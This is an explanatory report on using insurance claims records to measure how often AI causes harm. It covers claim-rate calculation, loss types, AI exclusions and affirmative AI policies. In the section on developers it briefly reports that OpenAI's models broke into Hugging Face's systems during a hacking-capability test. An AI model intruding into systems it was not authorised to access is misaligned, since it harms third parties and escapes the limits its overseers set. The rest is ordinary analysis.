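# Insurance claims records as evidence of how often AI causes harm

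## What an insurance claim records and how a claim rate is calculated

Insurance claims records are the files that insurers keep on the losses their customers ask them to pay for. Insurers have long used them to work out how often houses burn, cars collide and surgeons make costly mistakes, and to set prices accordingly. As companies hand more of their work to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, some of the resulting losses reach insurers too, such as when a chatbot gives a client false information, a fraudster clones a manager's voice to order a transfer, or a driverless car hits someone. Claims records could help show how often AI systems cause harm and at what cost, which is hard to learn by other means. How much they can help depends on what a claim file contains and how actuaries, the statisticians of the insurance trade, calculate a rate from many files.

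### How a policy divides a loss

An insurance policy is a contract for a fixed term, usually a year. The customer, or policyholder, pays a premium, and the insurer promises to pay for certain kinds of loss. The contract sets a retention, also called a deductible, which is the part of a loss the policyholder covers before the insurer pays anything. It also sets a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay.

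Suppose a company's insurance policy has a retention of $50,000, which is the part of a loss the company pays itself, and a limit of $1 million above it. If an AI tool makes a mistake that costs the company $30,000, the insurer pays nothing, and the company may never report it. If the mistake costs $400,000, the insurer pays $350,000. If it costs $3 million, the insurer pays $1 million and the company pays the other $2 million. The insurer's payments therefore exclude small losses and understate the largest.

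A claim is a policyholder's request that the insurer cover either the policyholder's own loss or a demand someone else has made against the policyholder. Insurance against such demands is called liability insurance.

### One claim from accident to closure

Friedland's *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques*, a Casualty Actuarial Society textbook, follows one car insurance claim from start to finish. The accident happens on November 15, 2008, two weeks before the one-year policy expires. The insurer learns of it on February 20, 2009, after a reporting delay of 97 days. Until then, the insurer has no record of the accident.

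Once notice arrives, a claims adjuster (the insurer's employee or contractor who handles the claim) opens a file and checks whether the policy covers the loss. The adjuster looks at the policy's dates, its limit and deductible, its exclusions, which are clauses that remove a kind of loss from the policy, and the extent of the injury and of anyone's fault. IRMI, a publisher of insurance reference works, describes the same investigation as settling how far the coverage applies, whom it applies to, what the claim is worth and how much money to hold against it. That last sum is the reserve. In Friedland's example the file then develops like this:

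| Date | Entry in the file | Paid so far | Paid plus reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 20, 2009 | Notice of the claim; first reserve | $0 | $15,000 |
| Apr 1, 2009 | $1,500 to the injured person for medical expenses | $1,500 | $15,000 |
| May 1, 2009 | $500 to an outside adjuster, because the insurer doubts the claim | $2,000 | $15,500 |
| Sep 1, 2009 | Increase in the reserve to $30,000 | $2,000 | $32,000 |
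| Mar 1, 2010 | $24,000 for lost wages and more medical expenses; closure | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Jan 25, 2011 | Reopening, with new reserves for the claim and for lawyers | $26,000 | $46,000 |
| Apr 15, 2011 | $5,000 for lawyers | $31,000 | $46,000 |
| Sep 1, 2011 | $12,000 to the injured person | $43,000 | $48,000 |
| Mar 1, 2012 | $6,000 for lawyers; final closure | $49,000 | $49,000 |

At the end of 2010, this claim was recorded as closed at a cost of $26,000, a little over half of what the insurer eventually paid. The final total included $11,000 for lawyers.

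Insurers use judgment to set a reserve, and they do it in different ways. Friedland describes a malpractice claim under a policy with a $1 million limit, where the insurer's lawyer sees an 80% chance of paying nothing and a 20% chance of paying the full limit. One insurer would enter $0, the most likely outcome. Another would enter $200,000, the average of the two outcomes weighted by their chances, and a third would enter the full $1 million. In data combined from several insurers, some of the differences in reserves on open claims will therefore come from how each insurer sets them.

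A New Hampshire statute, as reproduced on the legal site CounselStack, says a claim file includes notices, correspondence, releases, copies of checks and whatever else supports the handling of the claim. Actuaries analyze a much smaller set of information. The same society's pricing textbook, by Werner and Modlin, describes a typical claims database as containing numbers that identify the policy, the claim and the claimant; the dates of the loss, the report and each transaction; whether the claim is open or closed; the payments, the reserve and the legal costs; and any amounts that the insurer recovers from others. Some insurers add characteristics of the claim, such as the type of injury. If an AI system played a part in the loss, the insurer would have to record that among these optional characteristics, or it would appear only in the correspondence.

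### Where an AI loss lands

Insurers divide their business into lines, each with its own policies, prices and databases. No single line covers AI, and the losses it causes could fall under at least six.

Cyber insurance pays for data breaches, ransomware and similar attacks on a company's computer systems. Professional liability, also called errors and omissions, covers mistakes in services the policyholder performs for others, and its technology version covers technology products that fail to work as intended. General liability covers injuries to other people and damage to their property in the ordinary course of business. Product liability protects a maker or seller against liability for a "defective condition" in the product, according to the *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. Directors' and officers' liability protects the people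 who run a company when someone sues them over how they ran it, for example in a shareholder suit over exaggerated statements about the company's AI. Auto insurance covers vehicles and the harm they cause.

The same AI tool can cause harms that fall under different lines of insurance. Buchalter's *Are You Covered for the Risk?* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the example of a developer that licenses an AI tool which produces inaccurate results. The technology version of professional liability may cover the client's claim, but it typically excludes bodily injury, so coverage for a patient injured by the same tool would have to come from the general liability policy, if that policy applies. Even lawyers can be unsure which line applies. In *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the lawyer Thomas Bentz asks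 whether an injury caused by an AI program belongs under general liability or cyber.

One event can also lead to claims on several lines of insurance. After a car with driver-assistance software crashes, injured people may claim on the driver's auto policy and also sue the manufacturer, which may then claim on its product liability policy. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told Banham (2025), in *Ill-Fitting AI Coverage*, that real AI cases had already involved eight different insurance policies. The broker Gallagher asked insurance professionals where they expected AI losses, and its *Classes of business insurance professionals expect to see losses emanating from AI* gives 33% for cyber, 30% for product liability, 21% for professional and directors' liability together, and 19% for general liability and auto together. These expectations are weak evidence of where claims have arisen,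 but they suggest that an insurer selling only cyber cover would see only some of the losses. Insurers see still fewer where policies exclude them, and Lockton's *SPOTLIGHT* describes clauses that some insurers have written to remove AI losses from certain lines.

### Which year a claim belongs to

To compute a yearly rate, an actuary has to assign each claim to a year, and policies do this in two ways. An occurrence policy uses the date of the event. In IRMI's example, a contractor's general liability policy covers an injury that happens during the policy period, even if the injured person makes the claim later. Likewise, in Friedland's car accident example, the insurer was notified after the policy had ended and still paid under it.

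Coverage under a claims-made policy depends on when the claim is made. Virginia's Administrative Code, at 14VAC5-335-20, defines such a policy as one that covers liability for an act or injury that occurs after a "retroactive date" in the contract and before the coverage ends, if the claim is first made during the policy period or an agreed extension. Directors' and officers' policies are commonly claims-made. These policies have to define when a claim is made, and the definitions vary considerably. One policy quoted by the trade publication PropertyCasualty360 (2024) uses the day an executive officer first receives written notice of the claim.

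If a company rejects a job applicant in 2024 using a biased AI tool and the applicant sues in 2026, the loss counts toward 2026 under a claims-made policy and toward 2024 under an occurrence policy. A rise in claims under claims-made policies in 2026 could therefore come from harm that older AI models caused two years earlier.

Occurrence counts have the opposite problem, because the latest years are always incomplete. Actuaries call the missing claims "incurred but not reported" and estimate how many there will be. Friedland writes that insurers know the final cost within a year or two in some property and auto lines, but that it can take many years, sometimes decades, in general liability. In the 2008 US industry data that Friedland cites, adjusters' reserves on individual known claims made up less than half of what insurers expected still to pay, and actuaries had to estimate the rest.

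### From claims to a rate

An actuary calculates a claim rate by dividing the number of claims by exposure, the amount of insured activity that could have produced them. The unit of exposure depends on the type of insurance. For home insurance it is one house covered for one year, while for US workers' compensation, which pays for injuries at work, it is usually $100 of payroll. A common unit for business policies is the policy-year, which is one policy in force for one year, so a policy that the customer cancels after nine months counts as 0.75 policy-years.

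Werner and Modlin compute the three ratios below for the same invented insurer with 2,000,000 units of exposure, 100,000 claims, $300 million in losses and $400 million in premiums.

- Claim frequency is the number of claims divided by the exposure: 100,000 / 2,000,000, or 5%.
- Severity is the average cost of a claim: $300 million / 100,000, or $3,000.
- The loss ratio is the cost of claims divided by the premiums earned in the same period: $300 million / $400 million, or 75%.

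Multiplying frequency by severity gives the average loss per unit of exposure, here $150. Frequency and severity are more useful than the loss ratio for measuring how much harm AI does, because the loss ratio also depends on price. An insurer that doubled its premiums would halve its loss ratio with no change in the harm. Insurers and journalists often report loss ratios because they show whether a line of insurance makes money.

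Claim frequency depends on which claims are counted. In one of Werner and Modlin's examples, an insurer opens a claim with a $15,000 reserve, pays a law firm $1,000, and closes the file without paying the claimant. An actuary counting all reported claims would include it, but one counting only claims that led to a payment to the claimant would not. Werner and Modlin advise recording which definition the calculation used.

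### What a small number of claims can show

Suppose that an insurer has 4,000 policy-years of cover for companies that use AI, and 12 claims. The frequency is 12 / 4,000, or 3 claims per 1,000 policy-years. Chance plays a large part in a count of 12, though, and another year with the same underlying risk might have brought 8 or 17. The usual way to allow for this is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that happen independently at a steady rate. If the expected number of claims is *m*, the probability of seeing exactly *k* is

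*P(k)* = *e*^(−*m*) · *m*^*k* / *k*!

The 95% interval for *m*, the expected number of claims, contains the values that fit reasonably well with the observed 12. It runs from 6.2 to 21.0. If *m* were 6.2, the insurer would see 12 or more claims only 2.5% of the time, and if *m* were 21.0, it would see 12 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Dividing by 4,000 policy-years gives a rate of about 1.6 to 5.2 claims per 1,000 policy-years. The top of this range is more than three times the bottom, so the insurer could not tell from these figures whether companies with AI have the same claim rate as others or double that rate. With ten times the data, 120 claims in 40,000 policy-years, the range narrows to about 2.5 to 3.6.

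An insurer with no claims can still estimate an upper bound on the claim rate, but the bound is loose when there are few policy-years. When *k* is zero, the formula reduces to *e*^(−*m*), which equals 5% when *m* is about 3. If the true rate were 3 per 1,000, an insurer with 1,000 policy-years would therefore have about a 5% chance of no claims, so having none is compatible with any rate up to about that level. For a new AI product with 200 policy-years and no claims, the same bound is about 15 per 1,000.

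These intervals account only for chance. If the 12 claims were only 60% of those that would eventually arrive, the final count would be 20 and the rate 5 per 1,000, which is near the top of the interval even before allowing for chance. If one faulty AI model caused several of the claims, they were not independent, and the true uncertainty is greater than the formula gives.

### Why the exposure count matters

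The best-known public lists of AI harms count incidents but not the total use needed to calculate a rate. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes two of them. Contributors submit cases to the AI Incident Database, and the OECD's monitor draws clusters of articles from a news platform, so both depend on what the press covers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, adds that such lists miss unreported cases and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Better coverage would still leave out the number of people or firms that used the systems without harm. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) notes that reported incidents have grown over the years. If incidents doubled while use quadrupled, the risk per use would have fallen by half, but a list of incidents could show the same increase if AI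 had become more dangerous. An insurer knows how many policies it sold and for how long, including those that never produced a claim.

Policy-years are only a rough measure of AI use. A firm with one chatbot on its website and a firm that runs thousands of AI agents may each count as one policy-year. Workers' compensation insurers solved a similar problem by counting payroll, which grows with the amount of work that could injure someone. An AI equivalent would need to measure how much work the systems do.

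Policyholders may also differ from people and firms without insurance. Adverse selection is the tendency of people or firms with a higher than average chance of loss to buy more insurance. Moral hazard is the tendency of those with insurance to take less care because the insurer will bear the cost. Both raise the claim rate among policyholders. Insurers lower it when they turn down applicants who look careless, so the rate among policyholders may be higher or lower than the rate among all firms that use AI.

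## What insurers' own records show about AI losses

Most insurers cannot yet tell which of their claims involve AI, according to Allianz Commercial, the arm of the German insurer Allianz that covers businesses (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*). Allianz Commercial has set up a center to follow such claims, and in November 2026 it published a report on what it had seen so far, *Artificial intelligence: loss scenarios and claims developments*.

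Allianz Commercial has confirmed few AI losses. It is following AI-related claims worth millions of euros, according to its press release *Reported AI losses understate the true risk* (2026). But on current claims data, AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers. In Allianz's *AI Risk*, Michael Daum calls the claims picture "relatively calm."

Businesses worry about AI much more than these claims would suggest. For the *Allianz Risk Barometer 2026* (2026), Allianz Commercial surveyed 3,338 people in 97 countries and territories about the biggest risks to business. AI ranked second, up from tenth the year before, and 32% of respondents named it (Allianz Commercial, 2026). The survey measures concern, so it cannot show whether AI has caused losses.

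The press release doesn't give the number of AI claims or policies, so it can't be used to calculate how often claims occur. In it, Allianz Commercial mentions accidents that claimants blame on defective AI safety systems in vehicles, and shareholder suits over what executives said about AI. It expects that "these cases" could easily cost the insurance industry about $100 million. Hinton takes that to mean about $100 million each, but it could also mean all of them together. Either way, the figure is a forecast for disputes that are still open.

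Allianz Commercial also analyzed claims for business interruption, meaning income that a company loses while it cannot operate. It counted almost 8,000 over five years, worth almost €7 billion in all, or about €1.4 billion a year. A few AI claims of several million euros each would be very small by comparison.

### Allianz's four types of AI loss

Allianz Commercial sorts AI losses into four types by the role AI played. The definitions below come from its press release, and the examples come from Hinton's account of the report.

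| Type | What AI did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct AI loss | The AI system was the main cause, through a wrong action, decision, recommendation or output | The victim of a truck crash alleged that a driver-assistance system missed a vehicle in its blind spot |
| AI-related loss | AI was a material factor, but the loss arose from a wider business, legal or governance problem | Shareholders sue a company for "AI washing", or exaggerating what its AI can do |
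| AI-accelerated loss | AI helped someone carry out an attack or a fraud, or made it larger | A deepfake video call tricked an employee of the engineering firm Arup in 2024, and the firm lost £20 million |
| AI-dependency loss | Something else went wrong, and reliance on AI made the loss longer or more expensive | An outage hit a retailer's supply-chain platform, where AI handled forecasting, stock and warehouses; staff switched to paper and picked the wrong products |

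Only the direct type closely matches the question of how often AI systems cause harm. In an AI-washing case, a statement by executives hurt investors, and the AI product may have harmed nobody or may hardly have existed. Criminals tricked employees into sending money long before deepfakes, so some of the fraud losses in the accelerated type would have occurred without AI. Labelling a fraud claim as AI-related attributes the whole loss to AI.

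The dependency type has a similar problem. Hinton reports Daum's view that reliance on AI contributed more to the retailer's loss than the outage did. That may be right, but a warehouse running older automated software might also have struggled when its platform failed. To separate the effect of AI reliance from that of the outage, an insurer would have to compare the loss with one at a similar firm without AI.

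The types can overlap with each other and with older categories. Hinton gives the example of a facial recognition tool that violates people's privacy. An insurer could file the resulting claim under AI, privacy or both. Allianz is therefore building a set of cause-of-loss labels to use across all its lines of business. A claim filed under directors' and officers' liability, for instance, could then also be labelled as involving AI. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, similarly matches types of AI event to types of policy and lets each insurer fill in the details.

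Once insurers use such labels, the recorded number of AI claims will rise even if nothing else changes, because adjusters will start labeling AI involvement that previously appeared only in the correspondence. The early years of labeled data will therefore be a poor guide to the trend in AI losses.

### What insurance professionals report

Brokers arrange cover for businesses and often help them with claims, so they may hear about losses that insurers never label as AI-related. Gallagher first included insurance professionals in its yearly AI survey in 2026. One in five of them said a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the past year, and insurance fully covered just over half of these.

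The trade site Captive.com has since repeated the figure in *Gallagher Re*, an article about a report by the broker's reinsurance arm, which arranges insurance for insurers. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, in Insurance Business, also repeats it. The figure comes from the same survey each time, and Gallagher does not state how many insurance professionals answered it.

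One in five is a share of the professionals, and it says little about the share of clients that had a loss. Suppose each professional has *n* clients, and each client has the same independent chance *p* of an AI loss in a year. The chance that a professional sees at least one loss is then

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 20% of professionals have at least one client with an AI loss and each has 10 clients, the chance *p* that any one client has had a loss is about 2.2%. With 50 clients each, *p* is about 0.4%, and with 500 it is about 0.04%. The survey result is compatible with all three estimates, the highest of which is about 50 times the lowest. The survey does show that AI losses were already reaching ordinary brokers' clients by early 2026, even though one insurer had only a small number of confirmed claims.

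Other surveys mostly record expectations. Hinton reports that Allianz and The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' and officers' liability, asked 250 professionals in 25 countries about AI, and 86% expected AI claims to have a major impact on that line of insurance. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, surveyed 144 participants in mid-2025. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the association as saying the answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data in most cases". The association added that insurers collect little data on AI use when they sell a policy. Insurers are therefore short of exposure figures as well as claims.

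### The steps from a harm to a labeled claim

Before a harm involving AI shows up in an insurer's count of AI claims, several things have to happen.

Claims records can show an AI-related harm only if the victim or whoever is responsible has insurance, someone notices the harm, and someone works out that AI played a part. The harm may go unnoticed if, for example, a screening tool wrongly rejects a job applicant. Hinton notes that employees use public AI tools, or AI features inside other software, without approval and without leaving a record, and in many cases the technical evidence is missing too.

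The policy must then cover the loss, and the loss must exceed the retention, which many do not. CSIS mentions that a false answer from Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, far below the $50,000 retention in the earlier example of a company policy. Finally, the insurer must label the claim as involving AI.

This invented example starts with 10,000 harms and treats noticing a harm and connecting it to AI as one step. Each percentage is a share of the harms left in the row above.

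| Step | Share that passes | Harms left |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays a part in a harm | | 10,000 |
| The victim or the party responsible has insurance | 40% | 4,000 |
| Someone notices the harm and connects it to AI | 50% | 2,000 |
| The policy covers the loss | 50% | 1,000 |
| The loss exceeds the retention | 30% | 300 |
| The insurer labels the claim | 20% | 60 |

The insurer reports 60 AI claims, or 0.6% of the harms. If it trains its adjusters and they label 40% of the claims, it reports 120, and someone who saw only the published count might conclude that AI had become twice as harmful. Without that training, the count would stay at 60 even if the number of harms doubled to 20,000, as long as new exclusions cut the share of covered losses from 50% to 25%.

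An analyst could try to estimate the number of harms by dividing the 60 claims by 0.6%, which gives 10,000. But this requires all five percentages, and nobody knows them. Each might be a guess that could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If all five were off in the same direction, the combined error would be a factor of about 7.6 (1.5 to the fifth power), and the true number of harms could be anywhere from about 1,300 to 76,000. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, but the analyst couldn't know whether they had.

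The insurer paid for the 240 claims it did not label, and it may have paid for some of the harms that nobody connected to AI. Those losses are in its files under headings such as cyber or product liability, and rereading the files might uncover them. Better labels could not recover the harms it never paid for because the victim had no insurance, the policy excluded the harm or the loss fell below the retention. Changes in the insurance market during 2026 affect both the unlabelled losses and the harms the insurer did not pay for.

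### Silent coverage

Most policies in force were written without AI in mind. A policy that neither mentions nor excludes AI losses may cover them by default, which insurers call silent coverage. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this to "silent cyber" about twenty years ago, when insurers realized that their standard property and liability policies covered hacking and data breaches they had not priced in. They responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies.

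Insurers are fairly open about having done the same with AI. Evan Greenberg, who runs the large US insurer Chubb, told analysts in October 2026 that AI liability was "not contemplated in casualty underwriting to date" (Hemenway 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*). Casualty means mainly liability insurance. In a July 2026 report cited by CSIS, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent coverage that nobody had priced. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks, such as moving money, with little supervision. AIUC sells insurance for AI, so it gains if companies distrust their existing policies.

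Under silent coverage, where a policy covers AI losses without mentioning AI, the insurer pays the claim and the adjuster records it under general or professional liability as usual, so the category doesn't show that AI was involved. The insurer also never asked about AI when it sold the policy. Even someone who reread every claim and found the ones involving AI couldn't calculate a rate, because they wouldn't know how much policyholders used AI.

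Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* describes AI as multiplying existing risks more than creating new kinds of claims. One event can lead to claims on several lines of insurance, so an insurer that added up AI-labeled claims across lines would count some events more than once.

### AI exclusions

In January 2026 insurers gained a standard way to remove these losses. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk, drafts the forms on which most US general liability policies are based, and it issued optional clauses that exclude generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of three of them:

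- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (a category that includes defamation) from the general liability policy if they arise out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for products and completed work.

The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by Big "I", an association of US insurance agents. Lyons expects disputes over how far such clauses reach. A chatbot clearly meets the definition, but a vision system that warns a truck driver about a car in the blind spot might not, depending on what counts as a "response". One insurer could therefore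 record the truck crash on Allianz's list as a direct AI loss, while another could treat it as unrelated to the exclusion.

State regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages, the news site The Information reported in April 2026. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers had applied, and Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

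State filings show which AI exclusions insurers may use, but it is less clear how often they use them. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, searched state filings and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia by July 31. Of these, 2,369 were in force, up from none in mid-2025. But an insurer that files in thirty states can account for thirty records, and it may leave an exclusion off its policies even after the form is in force. CSIS notes that AIG obtained the option to use such exclusions but said it had no current plans to do so. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

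Some insurers have written their own, broader clauses. W.R. Berkley's version, for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability, bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, as quoted by CSIS. A mere allegation that AI was involved could give the insurer grounds to refuse a claim. John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, said that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers have a reason to dislike the clauses because they have to sell these policies.

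AI exclusions affect claims records mainly by removing the excluded losses from them. A company that knows its policy excludes AI may not submit a claim. If it does, the insurer closes the file without payment, and some counts of claims leave such files out. Recorded losses will decline gradually because policies renew at different times of the year, and a 2025 occurrence policy without the exclusion still covers a 2025 injury reported in 2028.

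AI exclusions also give policyholders a reason to leave AI out of their description of a loss, and insurers a reason to look for it, perhaps for the first time. Insurers could therefore identify AI more often in the claims they do receive, and "alleged use" wording could lead them to record it where it played no real part. These changed incentives would make records from before and after an exclusion took effect less comparable.

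Insurers are also excluding AI before they have much loss data. In February 2026 Paige Cheasley of Gallagher predicted that carriers would not want to be the first to exclude it and would rather "wait to see what claims come in", but many filed exclusions anyway. If they now use these exclusions widely, general liability claims files will not show whether the exclusions were necessary.

Many business insurance policies already excluded AI risks before 2026. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, published a table adapted from work by the broker Aon that set 14 kinds of AI risk against eight lines of business insurance. CSIS counted the 112 cells and found cover available in 13, limited in nine and excluded in the other 90, about 80%. That percentage overstates the gap in cover, because a business needs only one policy that covers each risk. At that point,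 cover for injuries caused by defective AI was still available under product and general liability policies. Discrimination by a hiring tool fell under employment practices liability, which pays when workers or applicants sue.

### Policies that name AI

A smaller group of insurers has gone the other way and sells affirmative coverage, which names AI losses expressly. The law firm Fenwick describes both responses as ways out of the ambiguity of silent coverage and says that exclusions are the more common. CSIS lists several of the new products, and they pay for quite different things:

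| Insurer or product | What it covers | Limit or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure, since 2018 | An AI system that performs below an agreed accuracy or error rate | Requires an agreed target for each system |
| AXA XL's cyber endorsement, since October 2024 | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only firms that develop or deploy their own generative models, not users of services such as ChatGPT |
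| Armilla AI | Underperformance, false outputs, regulatory violations | Up to $25 million per customer |
| Testudo, since January 2026 | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | Claims-made |
| AIUC | AI losses, with the voice-software company ElevenLabs among its customers | Up to $50 million per customer |

Claims under affirmative AI policies are already labeled as AI-related, and the insurer knows how many policies it sold. It may also know a good deal about its customers, because some insurers ask about applicants' AI before covering them. Underwriters at Beazley, for example, ask structured questions about how an applicant governs its AI. Affirmative policies could therefore produce the first real claim rates for AI.

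The claim rates won't be very informative for some time, because the products are new and have few customers. As the earlier example showed, an insurer with 200 policy-years and no claims can rule out only rates above about 15 per 1,000 policy-years. The customers are also unusual, because of adverse selection and because insurers reject some applicants.

The insurers also could not simply pool their claims, because their policies cover different events. Under aiSure, a company can claim when an AI tool misses its accuracy target, even if the errors hurt nobody outside the company. Testudo's policy covers litigation, so its claims would leave out harmful errors that never lead to a lawsuit. A combined figure would mix poor performance with legal disputes, and it would rise whenever an insurer launched a product that made it easier to claim.

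### Developers that carry their own losses

The largest AI developers face claims bigger than insurers will cover. OpenAI has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report cited by CSIS. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, which arranged the policy, said that insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover companies that provide AI models. Anthropic is using its own funds to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A policy the size of OpenAI's would have covered at most a fifth of that.

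Both companies have reportedly considered a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and uses to insure itself. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks since the 2010s. A captive keeps claims files, but they cover only one company, and no outside insurer sees them unless the captive buys reinsurance. The most expensive AI losses are therefore among the least likely to appear in the insurance industry's statistics. Court records and company accounts would be better sources on these losses.

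Developers' contracts determine who reports the smaller losses. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, CSIS says, and other developers offer comparable terms. A company that paid $40,000 in that period and lost $2 million because of a model's error could recover at most $40,000 from the developer, and the company or its insurer would bear the rest. However, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google protect their customers against copyright infringement claims.

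Injury and discrimination claims over a developer's model will thus tend to be spread across the files of many deployers, often below their retentions, while copyright claims will tend to end up with the developer, which may be paying them out of its own pocket. An insurer that looked only at its deployer customers would see almost no copyright losses from AI and might conclude that they were rare.

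Some disputes may never reach an insurer. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked it for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for community defenses. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote about the case. The demand would enter an insurer's records only if OpenAI reported it to one.

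Companies may also find that their existing policies do not cover losses caused by their own AI agents. Some cyber and technology policies refer to the actions of a "user", and CSIS warns that if the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what an agent does on its own. ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for agents too.

### Harms that no policy would record

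Some harms would be missing from claims records even if every company had full AI cover and every insurer labeled its claims. Insurance pays for financial losses and legal liabilities, so the records omit harms that are neither. A student who learns less because a chatbot does the homework has no claim against anyone. Neither does a town whose residents believe an invented story about a local official, although the official might sue for defamation. When a company lawfully dismisses staff because software can do their work, its insurer has nothing to pay.

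Other harms are too small or too spread out to lead to claims. If a faulty pricing tool overcharges a million customers by $2 each, few would complain, and the $2 million total might enter the records only if someone organized a class action. Other harms go unnoticed. A patient who recovers more slowly after following a chatbot's bad advice has no way to know how quickly they would have recovered without it.

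Insurers' records also leave out near misses, because an insurer hears about a mistake only after it has cost someone money. In the Geneva Association's survey of corporate insurance buyers, a significant portion had seen generative AI produce inaccurate or misleading output. Many of these errors presumably cost nothing because an employee caught them. They would still be useful to know about, since the same error may get through next time.

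### Are the hidden losses large?

Daum believes the confirmed losses are "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg", partly because AI probably contributed to other past losses where nobody can prove its role, and partly because he expects more losses to come. Allianz argues that losses usually lag behind the adoption of a technology, and points to rising numbers of incidents and lawsuits.

The claims files almost certainly undercount AI's involvement. Most insurers do not track it, companies often do not know which of their tools use it, and silent coverage gives nobody a reason to ask. These reasons do not show how large the undercount is, and the press release does not estimate it. Allianz also sells insurance and advice on managing risk, so it benefits from warning about hidden losses, though that does not make the warning wrong.

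Claims totals include losses involving AI, whatever label insurers give them. If AI had made cyberattacks much more damaging for insured companies, total cyber claims should have grown, but in 2025 they did not. Allianz expected about 700 cyber claims that year, roughly the same as before, and said that insured losses from ransomware had fallen, according to African Eye Report's *Cyber Insureds Gain Momentum Against Attackers, but Supply Chain Challenges Remain* (2025). Evidence from outside insurers' files offers some support. Firms that use AI in their work, which make up much of the market for business insurance, barely appear in a study of AI incidents and lawsuits, according to Sellers (2026) in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*.

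AI losses may simply have been low, at least up to the end of 2025. But the cyber totals are weaker evidence of this than they look, because companies' defenses were improving at the same time. Allianz credits its customers' better detection and response for the fall in ransomware losses, and Insurance Insider's *Severity and frequency of insured cyberattacks down in 2025* (2025) notes a widening gap between insured and uninsured attacks. AI could have made attackers more dangerous while insured firms, some of them using AI for defense, improved enough to offset the added danger. The totals also exclude 2026, when, according to CSIS, the security firm Sysdig documented the first ransomware operation that an AI agent ran from start to finish after a human chose the target.

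Allianz's figures can make it hard to tell AI losses from ordinary ones. In its 2025 announcement, Daum said that a ransomware attack that reaches data theft and encryption can cost 1,000 times as much as one the victim detects and contains early. The November 2026 press release gives the same ratio for "an AI-enhanced ransomware attack". The ratio may well be correct for both, but then it describes how much early detection saves, and AI's contribution to the cost is still unknown.

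Correcting the undercount could also lead to an overcount. Daum says AI often aggravates a loss rather than directly causing it. If insurers labeled every such claim, and every AI-washing suit, they would count losses that would have happened anyway or that came from people's statements about AI. Total losses *involving* AI are almost certainly higher than the confirmed figures. It is less clear whether losses *caused* by AI are much higher, and for 2025 the evidence leans slightly toward no.

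An insurer could get a better answer by drawing a random sample of closed claims from every line, having adjusters read them in full, and recording where AI played a part and whether the loss would probably have happened without it. If adjusters read 1,000 claims not labeled as involving AI and found AI in 30, the estimated rate among such claims would be 3%, with a 95% interval of about 2.0% to 4.3%. An insurer with 100,000 of these claims would have about 2,000 to 4,300 hidden cases. The result would still be a minimum, because adjusters can find AI only where somebody left a trace of it in the file.

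## What lawsuits and public incident lists add

Until insurers review their old claims for AI involvement, people outside the industry have to rely on public evidence from lawsuits and news reports, which several organizations collect into incident databases. These sources include harms that no insurer paid for, but they don't show how much people used AI without trouble. A team led by an AI insurer has tried to supply that information.

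### How the lists collect cases

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and from subject experts, and editors review them before giving an event a number. The numbers on its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, had reached 1697 by late September 2026.

The editors also go looking for cases, and where they look affects the list. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes the 148 incidents the database added from May to July. Reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election led Atherton to work backward through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred in a place.

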